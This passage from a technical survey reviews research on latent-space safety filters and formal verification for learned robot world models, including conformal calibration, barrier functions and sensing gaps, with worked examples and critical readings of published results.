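The margin now depends on how similar the current latent state is to that of the user's image. Conformal prediction sets the degree of similarity that counts as a failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the user's image, so a single network learns V for many failures.

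The team tested the simulated car with 50 images, each making a different part of the area off limits. The filter wrongly judged 8.2% of the unsafe states to be safe, compared with 4.1% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. When the team measured similarity directly between the world model's latent vectors, the filter misjudged 48% of the unsafe states. Two latent vectors can therefore be close together even when the situations they represent differ in how dangerous they are.

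The method works because an additional network converts latent vectors so that their similarity reflects physical distance. The team trained this network with the car's true positions, or with the positions of the chocolates in 300 labelled recordings. This part of the latent state has a physical meaning only because someone supplied those measurements.

The converted vector worked well for comparing positions but predicted motion poorly because it had lost the car's heading. The safe policy avoided the failure from 50.4% of the starting states when V received only converted vectors, and from 92.4% when V received the original ones.

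Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's image resembles those in the training data. They also calibrate the similarity threshold but apply it to V, which is valid only if V's error is negligible.

### Smaller corrections

A filter that switches to the safe policy at the last moment may prevent a spill and still ruin the task, because the safe policy has no interest in lifting the bag. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. In Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

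V(next state) ≥ αV(present state)

With α = 0.9 and a current value of 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.45. The robot can therefore approach danger, but more and more slowly.

This requires a V that declines gradually, which the original classifier does not produce because its output jumps from clearly positive to clearly negative at the moment of failure. Almost all actions therefore look equally safe until it is too late for a small correction. To fix this, the team trained the classifier with a penalty that makes its output change gradually between safe and failed examples. They also trained V on actions from the task policy, because data from the safe policy alone contain few of the actions the filter has to check.

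They prove that the steepness of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of ℓ. The theorem requires γL < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. With γ = 0.99, L must be below about 1.01. This condition may well fail for a bag that is about to tip over, since a small difference in the grip can decide whether it spills. The theorem also shows only that a smooth ℓ is sufficient for a smooth V. The evidence that the classifier needs to be smooth comes from experiments.

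In one of these experiments, an arm again had to lift a bag of Skittles, with 20 runs from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Sweets spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to safe policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, original classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

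The switching filter turned every spill into a run in which the arm never lifted the bag. With the barrier function and the smooth classifier, the arm completed most of these runs. Even if future runs are exactly like the tested ones, no spills in 60 runs is consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The team claims no formal guarantee, since the latent state, the dynamics and V are learned approximations. The filter can also push the arm into situations that are new to the task policy, which may then be unable to finish the task.

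### The worst plausible outcome

An average over possible outcomes is a poor basis for safety when the same action can end well or badly. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the example of an arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Whether the egg lands properly or flips over may depend on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot cannot observe. Their filter replaces the average with the worst outcome in a set F of plausible predictions:

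V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over f in F of E V(z′) }

Each f in F is an alternative to the world model's own prediction of the next latent state z′.

When the state consists of physical quantities, engineers can define such a set directly, for example by including all wind speeds up to a certain limit. They can't do this for latent coordinates that have no known physical meaning. Seo and Bajcsy therefore admit a prediction to F only if it is close enough to the world model's own prediction and leads to latent states that resemble those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets the thresholds for both conditions from whole recorded runs, so the guarantee for the first condition covers all steps of a new run at once. A second network then searches F for the outcome that lowers V the most, while the safe policy learns to counter it.

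In a simulated test, an arm had to tilt one block so that another slid from it onto a third. The weight, friction and bounciness of the sliding block varied from run to run. With a DreamerV3 task policy, 54% of runs failed both without a filter and with one that uses averages. The new filter reduced this to 19% and raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. Without the condition that latent states resemble the training data, the filter predicted failure everywhere and the arm never completed the task. In the test with the real arm and the fried egg, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

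These results depend on the real outcome lying in F. The conformal guarantee ensures this with a chosen probability, but only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. If a spatula is much more slippery than any in the recordings, the egg may move in a way that F does not contain. The second network's search for the worst outcome in F is also approximate, so it may miss that outcome, in which case V is still too high.

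## Overheated wax and spilled rice: hazards missing from the latent state

The filters for the bag of sweets and the fried egg depend on failures being visible in images. But a pan of wax can overheat before a colour image shows it, and an opaque bottle looks the same whether it is full or empty. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish two ways a world model can fail to represent such a hazard.

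- **Estimation gap:** The current observation does not reveal the quantity that determines whether the state is safe. Colour images of the wax do not show its temperature.
- **Prediction gap:** The failure is visible once it has happened, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming. Anyone can see rice on the table, but not whether the bottle still contains rice to spill.

With an estimation gap, a person labeling the images will get some labels wrong, whereas with a prediction gap the labels are right but the warning may come too late.

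### A pan of wax on a hot plate

In the wax experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. The task policy only holds the pan in place, so the filter has to take over in time and lift it. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs under remote control, some safe and some unsafe, and used 140 for training and 40 for testing. They filmed the runs with a colour camera and an infrared camera, and took the failure labels from the infrared images. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on both, then built a latent safety filter in each.

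The colour-only filter lifted the pan in three of 20 trials (15%, 95% confidence interval 4% to 39%). The filter with infrared images lifted the pan reliably and took over just before the wax reached the limit.

The colour-only filter usually took over early enough, at an average infrared brightness of 0.59, while the failure region began at 0.75. But it then left the pan on the heat. Its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a failure, and the safe policy had learned from such predictions not to lift. A trial also ended when the filter's own classifier signalled a failure, so the 85% counts pans that were never lifted, not wax that was measured above 72°C.

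A simulated version shows what a filter can learn when its only evidence of a hazard is delayed. A vehicle heats up inside a circular hot region and cools down outside it, and it must leave before its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hotter vehicle looks brighter in the infrared images, but in the colour images an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the hot region. The safe policy accelerated out of the region when it had both kinds of image, but stopped inside when it had only colour. The vehicle overheated there, but no image showed it burnt, so the policy had avoided failure by the classifier's standard.

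### How much an image reveals about safety

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 10% of states are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.469 bits. H(Y | X) is then 0 bits if the image always shows whether the state is safe, and 0.469 bits if the image is unrelated to safety.

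Nobody can compute H(Y | X) exactly for camera images, so the team estimates it with a linear probe. The encoder first turns each image into a vector. The probe then computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and converts it into a probability Q that the state is unsafe. The team adjusts these probabilities on held-out data so that they better match the observed frequencies. The estimate is

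I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − average of −log Q(correct label)

The right-hand side is a lower bound because no probe can have a smaller average penalty than H(Y | X), although an estimate from a finite sample also has sampling error. Dividing the right-hand side by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes. In the wax task this share was 0.221 for colour images and 0.801 for infrared images.

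The probe's plain accuracy on colour images was 0.87, which is much higher than 0.221 but may be misleading. Only about 10% of the wax samples in a related test were unsafe. If the probe's images had a similar mix, a program that always answered "safe" would have an accuracy of about 0.90.

Accuracy can also fail to show how much useful information a sensor provides. Suppose that 10 of 100 images show unsafe states. One sensor provides no information, so the best strategy is to answer "safe" every time, which is right for 90 images. A second sensor flags 20 images, including all 10 unsafe ones, but cannot distinguish between those 20. The best guesses with this sensor are also right for 90 images, but it reduces the uncertainty from 0.469 bits to 0.2 bits, or by 57%. A shield with the second sensor could prevent every failure by refusing 20 actions, whereas a shield with the first would have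 to refuse all 100.

The simulated vehicle showed the same pattern. Accuracy was 0.864 for colour and 0.982 for infrared, while the share of uncertainty removed was 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared.

The infrared results also show how far the estimate can fall below the true value. In the simulation, an infrared image completely determines the label, so the true share is 1, but the estimate was 0.909. Adding colour images lowered the estimate to 0.903, although an extra input cannot reduce the true information.

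A low score therefore does not prove that an image lacks the hazard. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an encrypted message. In principle, the message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns nothing. Computation can make information easier to use, but it cannot add any that the input lacks. The 0.221 for colour images might be higher with a better encoder or a more powerful probe. The failures of the colour-only filter are separate evidence that the gap mattered in practice.

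### Predicting failures without new images

The latent state can contain more information than the latest image because the world model also encodes earlier images and actions. Kim and colleagues therefore test it in two ways. First, they give the model five steps of recorded images and actions and check whether its classifier labels the present state correctly. Then they supply only the recorded actions for another 16 steps, or 5.3 seconds at three steps per second. This is called open-loop prediction because no new images correct the model. The safe policy trains on predictions of this kind.

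The percentages below follow from the published results for the wax task.

| World model | Test | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Present state | 15% | 0% |
| Colour | Open-loop prediction | 16% | 19% |
| Colour and infrared | Present state | 0.1% | 1% |
| Colour and infrared | Open-loop prediction | 0.4% | 20% |

Infrared images removed almost all false alarms, but both models missed about a fifth of the failures in open-loop prediction. These misses are hard to see in the F1 score. Adding infrared raises the open-loop score from 0.899 to 0.986, but a model that always answered "safe" would score about 0.946.

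### Extra sensors during training

An infrared camera may be too expensive or fragile to install on every robot, but a laboratory can use one as a "privileged" sensor while it trains the world model. This idea predates latent safety filters. Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, mention a robot that learned to pour from camera images while a thermal camera measured the liquid's level during training. Their method trains a second world model on all the sensors and uses it as a simulator to train a policy that will have fewer sensors. In ten simulated tasks, these policies often did about as well as policies that kept the extra sensors. *PIGDreamer* (2025) applies a similar scheme to safe reinforcement learning and also discards the privileged world model after training.

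Kim and colleagues trained a third world model for the wax task. Its encoder receives only colour images, but its decoder has to reconstruct both the colour image and the infrared one. To do this well, the latent state has to contain an estimate of the temperature. Temperature is hard to estimate from a single colour image, but the sequence of images and actions can help, for example by showing how long the pan has been on the plate.

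This training added no information to the colour images, and the probe's score for them stayed about as low as before. But the latent state improved. The classifier misclassified 8.6% of safe states as unsafe, down from 15%, and still missed no failures in the present state. Open-loop predictions were correct 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the colour-only model and 97.5% for the model with infrared input.

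The effect on the robot was much larger. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it had the same input as the filter that had failed in 17. The world model had learned from training with infrared that lifting the pan keeps the wax from overheating, but the filter did not time the lift precisely. It took over at widely varying temperatures, usually earlier than necessary, while the filter with an infrared camera took over just before the limit.

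Acting too early was acceptable in this task because a lifted pan is safe at any temperature. A robot that had to heat the wax to 70°C without exceeding 72°C would need to know the temperature, and the trials provide no evidence that colour images would be enough to estimate it.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm handles an opaque bottle and must not spill rice from it. Touch sensors in the gripper can help reveal whether the bottle contains rice. One world model received colour images and touch, and the other received only colour images. Both models built on existing networks for interpreting images.

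The shield for the rice works differently from the one for the wax. The task policy proposes a sequence of 16 actions lasting about a second. The world model predicts the latent states for eight images over this sequence, and a classifier gives the probability of a spill in each. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the arm carries out the first eight actions and the policy plans again. Otherwise the arm stops.

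In 50 trials, the colour-only model rated a spill unlikely on more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Its classifier could recognise spilled rice, but by then it was too late for the shield to prevent the spill.

Touch helps with predictions in other tasks too. According to *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), camera-only models tend to predict that objects vanish, jump elsewhere or deform in impossible ways. Adding fingertip sensors raised a real robot's success rate by up to 35% in tasks such as pushing, wiping and stacking. The sensors made little difference when the robot reached through free space, where nothing touches the hand.

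### Calibrating the spill alarm

If the robot has to work with an unreliable prediction, the shield can at least lower its threshold. Kim and colleagues choose the threshold by conformal prediction, using recorded action sequences that caused a spill. For each one they note the highest spill probability that the model predicted, written p_max. The threshold ε then satisfies

P(p_max < ε | the actions cause a spill) ≤ α

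where α is the share of spills that the shield may let through. The team set α to 0.12 and used 50 calibration runs. If all 50 ended in a spill, ε is the sixth-lowest value of p_max. A new spill from the same source has a probability of at most 6/51, or 11.8%, of falling below it.

The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the colour-only shield had to stop the arm whenever its model put the probability of a spill at 2% or more. Both shields have the same guarantee about spills, but the colour-only one has to be much more cautious to achieve it. Kim and colleagues report that calibration made the robot safer but also more conservative.

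The guarantee sets no limit on how many harmless actions the shield refuses. In the worst case, the model's predictions are unrelated to whether the bottle contains rice, so harmless and dangerous actions receive the same distribution of scores. A threshold that lets through at most 12% of the dangerous actions then also lets through at most 12% of the harmless ones, so the shield refuses at least 88% of all actions.

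The guarantee is only an average, so a filter can meet it while missing one kind of hazard much more often. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed came from its own sensors, but only the camera images showed the block. The team calibrated every filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions.

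| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| From the world model, trained with safety labels too | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| From a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The world model's encoder had left the block out of the latent state, although the images showed it. The team confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

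A planner reached 39% of its goals with the first filter and 72% with the separate encoder. It also reached 72% without any filter, but it then hit the block or a wall in almost half of all runs. The separate encoder allowed wall contact in 6% of runs, compared with 1% for the first filter. All these results come from one maze and one world model.

### Hazards that leave no trace

A new encoder could recover the block because the images contained it, but no encoder can recover a hazard that is missing from the observation. Mootz and colleagues give a short proof. When two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state, so every filter that uses this latent state makes the same decision in both. Adding an infrared image to the training targets does not change this. Hu and colleagues likewise expect such targets to help when the deployed sensor's data are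 enough to work out what the privileged sensor would have measured.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate how much a sensor limits any controller, however large its network or long its training. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the best achievable average reward R* satisfies

D(R* ‖ R_blind) ≤ I(observation; state)

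R_blind is the best average reward a controller can get without a sensor. D measures how far apart two probabilities are, and is 0 only if they are equal. A sensor that provides no information therefore cannot raise the average reward above R_blind.

Suppose a bottle is full half the time, and the robot needs one action for a full bottle and another for an empty one. Without a sensor, it chooses correctly 50% of the time. With a sensor that provides a tenth of a bit of information about whether the bottle is full, it can choose correctly at most 68% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues extend this bound to longer tasks, where the controller may use all its past observations.

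A controller that cannot detect a hazard can still be safe if some action, such as lifting the pan, is safe in every state. Knowing that the hidden quantity stays within limits may also be enough. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) expresses this as a margin. If a filter's safety value for a latent state is 0.5, and the hidden quantity can lower the true value by at most 0.4, the true value is at least 0.1. Such a limit exists, for example, when disturbances to the hidden quantity die away on their own.

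No margin is large enough if the hidden quantity can grow without limit and the system becomes less safe as it grows. Mootz and colleagues demonstrate this with a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. In two simulated runs the pole moved identically, so the latent states and the controller's actions were the same at every moment. In the first run, the cart started at rest in the centre and left the track after 9 seconds. In the second, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and left the track at the opposite end from the first after 1.8 seconds.

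The latent dynamics were exact in both runs, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors would have found none. Even a monitor with the full history of latent states and actions could not have told the two runs apart, so calibrating a threshold after the encoder would not help. In this example the observation contains the cart's position, so a better encoder would solve the problem. If the sensors measured neither the position nor anything that depended on it, the robot would need another sensor.

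## Latent variables with physical names

A latent vector is hard to use in a proof if its coordinates do not correspond to named physical quantities, even if it contains everything relevant to safety. Delgrange and colleagues avoided this problem for a few yes-or-no facts by reserving bits of the latent code for them. Position, heading and speed vary continuously, so each needs more than one bit, and camera images do not come labelled with their values.

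Some researchers train an encoder first and then name regions of its latent space. Others assign the names during training, so that a particular coordinate always represents, say, position in metres.

### Regions named after steering commands

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) give the latent variables physical names after training. Their method, SEVIN, checks networks that steer a simulated car.

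1. **Record.** An autopilot drives the car around a single-lane track. The team saves each image from the front camera, reduced to 80 × 64 grey pixels, together with the steering command.
2. **Compress.** A variational autoencoder learns to turn the 5,120 pixel values into a code of eight numbers and back into an image. Training also pulls the codes towards a mixture of 16 bell-shaped distributions, which helps similar images get nearby codes.
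3. **Name the regions.** The team sorts the codes by steering command, for example into left (negative) and right (positive). They enclose sampled codes of each kind in a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and enlarge it slightly to include borderline cases.
4. **Join the networks.** The decoder D and the steering network F together form H(z) = F(D(z)), which maps a code z to a steering command.
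5. **Verify.** A network verifier computes bounds on H over a whole polytope.

The team checked five properties. Two concern direction. H(z) must be at most 0 throughout the "left" region and at least 0 throughout the "right" region. The other three concern size. For example, H(z) must lie between 0.1 and 0.4 in the region for commands between 0.1 and 0.4.

The direction properties are weak, because a network that always outputs 0 and never steers would satisfy both. The size properties exclude such a network.

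Parameshwaran and Wang tested two network designs, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. They also changed the images' brightness or added motion blur, and trained a separate autoencoder for each kind and degree of change.

| Images | Properties proved for NvidiaNet | Properties proved for ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
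| Brightness 50–150% | – | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | – | 5 of 5 |

All but one of the proofs took less than a second. When the team verified the direction properties directly on ranges of pixel values instead, the proofs took 3 to 5 seconds, about 7 to 11 times as long.

Each row of the table has its own decoder and regions, so a failure may come from the steering network or from strange images that the decoder generates in part of the region.

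### What a proof about "right turns" covers

The regions are named after commands rather than physical quantities. A car in a right-hand bend needs to steer right, and so does a car that has drifted to the left of its lane. Images from both cars would belong to the same region, so a proof about that region applies equally to a car in its lane and one that is leaving it.

Parameshwaran and Wang give two sources for the labels. Where they describe the data, the label is the autopilot's command, so a proof shows that the network steers in the same direction as the autopilot. In their formal definition, the label is the steering network's own output for the image. Under that definition, a network that steers left in right-hand bends can still pass, because those images are placed in the "left" region. The proof would then show only that the network treats similar images alike.

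Each region also covers only some of the codes of its kind, because the team keeps only those within two standard deviations of the region's centre. This cutoff would retain 95% of the values of a single normally distributed quantity, but only about 14% of codes made up of eight such quantities that vary independently and equally.

A polytope includes every blend of the codes at its corners. The method assumes that a blend of two "right" codes decodes to an image where a right turn is also correct. Training does not guarantee this, because a blend of the codes for two bends might decode to a straight road.

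The connection to camera images also depends on the assumption that the network steers almost the same for a reconstructed image as for the original. The team aims for a difference of about 1%, so a command of 0.2 should change by no more than 0.002. They can measure the difference on recorded images but do not prove that it stays this small for new ones.

Finally, the proofs concern one steering command at a time. The team writes the properties in a temporal logic, a language for statements about how a system behaves over time, but uses "always" to mean "for every code in the region". The proofs include no model of how the car moves, and the team leaves reachability analysis to future work. The ACAS Xu proofs have the same limitation, although their inputs have names such as distance and speed.

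### A map from latent state to physical state

Peper and colleagues set a stricter standard, which concerns both what the latent state means and how it changes. A world model is physically interpretable by their definition if there is a map v from latent states to physical states such that

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

for every latent state z. Here dyn is the learned latent rule and dyn_phys is the true dynamics. The physical state v(z) must consist of the smallest set of variables that fully describes those dynamics.

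Suppose that v maps the current latent state of the taxiing aircraft to a position of 5 metres and a heading error of 3 degrees. The equations of motion put the aircraft at 5.26 metres one second later. The learned rule must lead to a latent state that v maps to 5.26 metres and the correct new heading error. If this holds for every latent state, a proof about latent states translates into a proof about positions and headings.

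A trained network will satisfy the equation only approximately, and the definition does not include a tolerance. At 20 steps per second, an error of 1 centimetre per step can add up to 3.2 metres after 16 seconds, even if earlier errors do not grow.

The equation alone also does not fully determine v. Suppose v′ gives the same heading as v but a position 2 metres further to the right. The aircraft's sideways motion depends on its heading and speed, not its position, so v′ satisfies the equation as well as v does for any steering command. But v′ puts the runway's edge in the wrong place. Only a comparison with known positions can show which map is correct.

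### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Unsupervised disentanglement aims to train an encoder from a large collection of images alone, so that each coordinate of its code represents one separate factor of the scene, such as position or heading. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions.

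A case with two factors shows why. Let p and θ be position and heading, scaled so that each follows a standard bell curve and the two are independent. Now define

a = (p + θ)/√2 and b = (p − θ)/√2

The new numbers a and b are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A decoder can recover p and θ from a and b by adding and subtracting, then draw the same images. The two codes therefore fit any collection of images equally well, even though a and b each mix position with heading. More images do not help distinguish the codes, because both produce the same distribution of images.

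The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many alternative codes always exist in which every coordinate depends on every factor. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the well-separated codes without labels.

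The result holds even when the information is present. In the example, a and b together determine the position exactly, so a suitable map v exists, but finding v and measuring its error require labelled examples.

Later research on identifiability asks which extra conditions narrow down the possible codes. Three results are particularly relevant to controllers.

- **An additional observed variable.** Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the factors are independent once a further quantity, such as a class label or the time, is known. If this quantity changes the factors' distributions in enough different ways, the data determine each factor up to its order in the code and a separate transformation of each coordinate.
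- **Pairs of images.** In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues use pairs in which some factors have changed and others have not. Under their assumptions, it is enough to know how many factors changed, without knowing which.
- **Known dynamics.** Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, show that exact knowledge of how the factors evolve determines them up to the symmetries of that evolution.

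None of these conditions alone determines a latent variable's physical name and unit. A separate transformation of each coordinate may turn a position of 10 metres into a latent value of 10 or 1,000. The sideways shift of the runway is a symmetry of the kind Ahuja and colleagues describe, so even perfect knowledge of the equations of motion would not be enough to locate the centreline.

### Four principles for building the names in

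Peper and colleagues rated 48 existing world models by how well their latent states correspond to physical quantities and how well their latent rules correspond to physics. None received the top rating for both. The team proposes four principles for closing this gap.

An encoder can separate the latent state by function, with different branches producing different parts of the latent vector. In a driving model, one branch might represent the car's own motion and its surroundings, another its motion relative to other vehicles, and a third everything else needed to draw the image.

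**Make the latent state respond correctly to changes in the image.** If a known change g to the image should have the effect h on the latent state, training penalises the difference

‖enc(g(x)) − h(enc(x))‖²

When the transformation g makes the scene brighter, the part of the latent state that represents position should stay the same, while a part that represents lighting should change. When g moves an object sideways, the part that represents position should change by the corresponding amount. TaxiNet would have needed the first property, because it recognised headings far less often in dark images than in bright ones.

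**Use whatever labels are available.** Exact values are best, but ranges, partial labels and general knowledge about motion also help. One penalty for unsteady motion is

(p(t) − 2p(t+1) + p(t+2))²

The penalty is 0 for positions of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 metres, and 1.44 for positions of 5.0, 5.1 and 4.0 metres. It discourages implausible jumps, but it also penalises correct predictions of a sudden swerve.

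One approach draws each object in the generated image with its own small decoder, then overlays the results. The idea is that a verifier could analyse each small decoder more easily than one large decoder for the entire image.

The experiments used images from the simulated tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The latent vector had 64 numbers, and the baseline model already had labels for the first few. Separating the encoder reduced the error in predicted physical states at longer horizons. Training on shifted images reduced it for Lunar Lander at all horizons but had less effect on Cart Pole. Labels for positions and angles also helped, especially with speeds estimated from how they changed.

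These experiments test predictions. The team did not run a verifier on any of the models, so the experiments do not test the claim that the principles make verification easier.

### A smaller decoder and a less accurate image

The fourth principle relates most directly to verification, and its results are the least favourable. Peper and colleagues compared one large decoder with three small ones.

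| Task | Decoder | Parameters | Average squared pixel error | Image similarity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Single | 200,259 | 0.029 | 0.997 |
| Cart Pole | Three parts | 144,665 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| Lunar Lander | Single | 360,773 | 0.188 | 0.869 |
| Lunar Lander | Three parts | 78,101 | 0.306 | 0.629 |

The team emphasises the 27.7% reduction in parameters on Cart Pole and calls the image quality comparable. The similarity score stays almost the same, but the average error rises by 81%. Most of a Cart Pole image is blank background, so the similarity score can easily be high even if the pole is at a slightly wrong angle. On Lunar Lander, the decoder shrinks by 78%, but the images become noticeably worse by both measures.

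The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the image either. The divided decoder has fewer layers, which would make it smaller in any case. It also receives the exact physical state, while the single decoder receives a learned latent vector. The lander's eight state variables do not describe the terrain, which varies from run to run, so no decoder can draw the correct hills from them. This may explain part of the drop in similarity.

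A proof would need either more named variables that describe the terrain or a verifier that covers every possible terrain.

Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of how easy a network is to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks that estimate the distance to an obstacle in the braking benchmark, allowing the verifier 10 hours of GPU time for each. The verifier proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, but only 55 with an attention network of almost the same size and accuracy. A larger attention network, with 1.73 million parameters, cut the average distance error from 38 to 17 centimetres, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with it.

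### Intervals in place of exact labels

Exact positions and angles for thousands of images can be expensive to obtain, but a map or a cheap sensor may provide a rough range. In *Towards Physically Interpretable World Models*, Mao and Ruchkin (2024) use such ranges to train an encoder. They assume that engineers know the form of the equations of motion but not the values of constants such as masses.

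1. The encoder turns an image into an estimate of each physical variable, with a mean and a spread.
2. The equations of motion compute the next state from this estimate and the action. Their unknown constants are adjustable, like the weights of a network.
3. The decoder draws the next image from the predicted state.
4. Training adjusts all three components together. It penalises errors in the image and estimates that disagree with the given ranges. One version of the method also penalises predicted images for which the controller would choose the wrong action.

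The method compares an estimate with a range by converting the range into a bell curve. The mean is the midpoint of the range, and the standard deviation is one sixth of its width. For example, a range from 4 to 10 metres has a mean of 7 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre.

This treats the midpoint of the range as a guess at the true position. If the encoder's spread is also 1 metre, an estimate with mean μ receives a penalty of (μ − 7)²/2, which is 0 at 7 metres and 4.5 at 10 metres. If the true position is 10 metres, the correct estimate therefore receives a higher penalty than a wrong estimate of 7 metres. Such errors can cancel over many images if the ranges lie randomly around the true positions, but not if every position in a fixed zone of a map has the same range.

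The experiments again used Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, each with 40,000 training runs of 50 steps, or two million time steps. Each time step had a range for the state, with a width of 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the whole range of possible values. Some ranges were centred on the true value, so their midpoints are exact labels, and others were shifted at random. The published errors are not reported separately for these two cases.

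The table gives the average error of the encoder's estimates for the version without the penalty on actions. The comparison model uses an ordinary learned predictor instead of the equations of motion. The errors have no stated units, so they can be compared only within each quantity.

| Quantity | Model | Exact labels | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | With equations | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.71 | 3.44 |
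| Cart position | Without equations | 0.56 | 2.05 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Pole angle | With equations | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.225 |
| Pole angle | Without equations | 0.479 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.199 |
| Lander, horizontal position | With equations | 0.197 | 0.139 | 0.170 | 0.193 |
| Lander, horizontal position | Without equations | 0.234 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Lander, vertical position | With equations | 0.546 | 0.519 | 0.543 | 0.553 |
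| Lander, vertical position | Without equations | 0.559 | 0.554 | 0.589 | 0.601 |

On Cart Pole, the equations help greatly when the ranges are narrow, but the advantage disappears at 10%. There, the model with equations estimates the angle worse than the model without them, and a second comparison model, with an error of 3.24, estimates the cart's position better than the model with equations. From 2.5% upward, doubling the width of the ranges doubles the error, so the precision of the latent state depends directly on the precision of the labels. On Lunar Lander, the advantage persists but is small, about 8% for the vertical position with the widest ranges.

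These figures cover positions and angles but not speeds, which a single image does not show. Mao and Ruchkin also report that their model predicts future positions and angles better than the comparison models on Cart Pole, and that it has a clear advantage on Lunar Lander for roughly the first 20 steps.

A proof or a shield needs a stated error, which an average error doesn't provide. Conformal prediction can supply one, but it usually requires calibration images with exact values, which this method is meant to avoid. Ranges can be used instead. For each calibration image, one can take the distance from the estimate to the farther end of the range, which is never smaller than the true error as long as the range contains the true value. But even a perfect estimate in the middle of a 2-metre range then counts as an error of 1 metre, so the stated error can't fall below half the width of the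 ranges.

### Constants with the right names and the wrong values

The method also learns the constants in the equations of motion, and on Cart Pole the masses and the force on the cart came out about five times too large. The reason is visible in the term from which the equations calculate the acceleration:

(F + m_p l ω² sin θ) / (m_p + m_c)

F is the force, m_p and m_c are the masses of the pole and the cart, l is the pole's length and ω is its rotation speed. Multiplying F and both masses by five multiplies the numerator and the denominator by five, so the motion stays the same. No recording of this system, even one with exact state labels, can be used to determine the correct scale. The learned pole length was also wrong, and this error does affect the predictions.

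The common factor is harmless as long as the model predicts only the motions it was trained on. But if an engineer used the learned masses to check whether the cart can withstand a 1-newton gust of wind, the model would predict a fifth of the real acceleration, and a dangerous gust could appear safe. A single measurement, such as the weight of the cart, would determine the factor.

On Lunar Lander, the unknown constants are the powers of the two kinds of engine. The learned power of the main engine was close to its true value.

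### Named latents in closed-loop proofs

Mao and Ruchkin name formal verification and run-time shielding as applications of physically interpretable latent states, but their experiments include neither. In a later version of the method, published in 2026, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin predict from two consecutive latent states, which lets the model infer speeds. Each time step comes with 50 noisy samples of the state instead of a range, and training pulls the latent state towards the samples' average.

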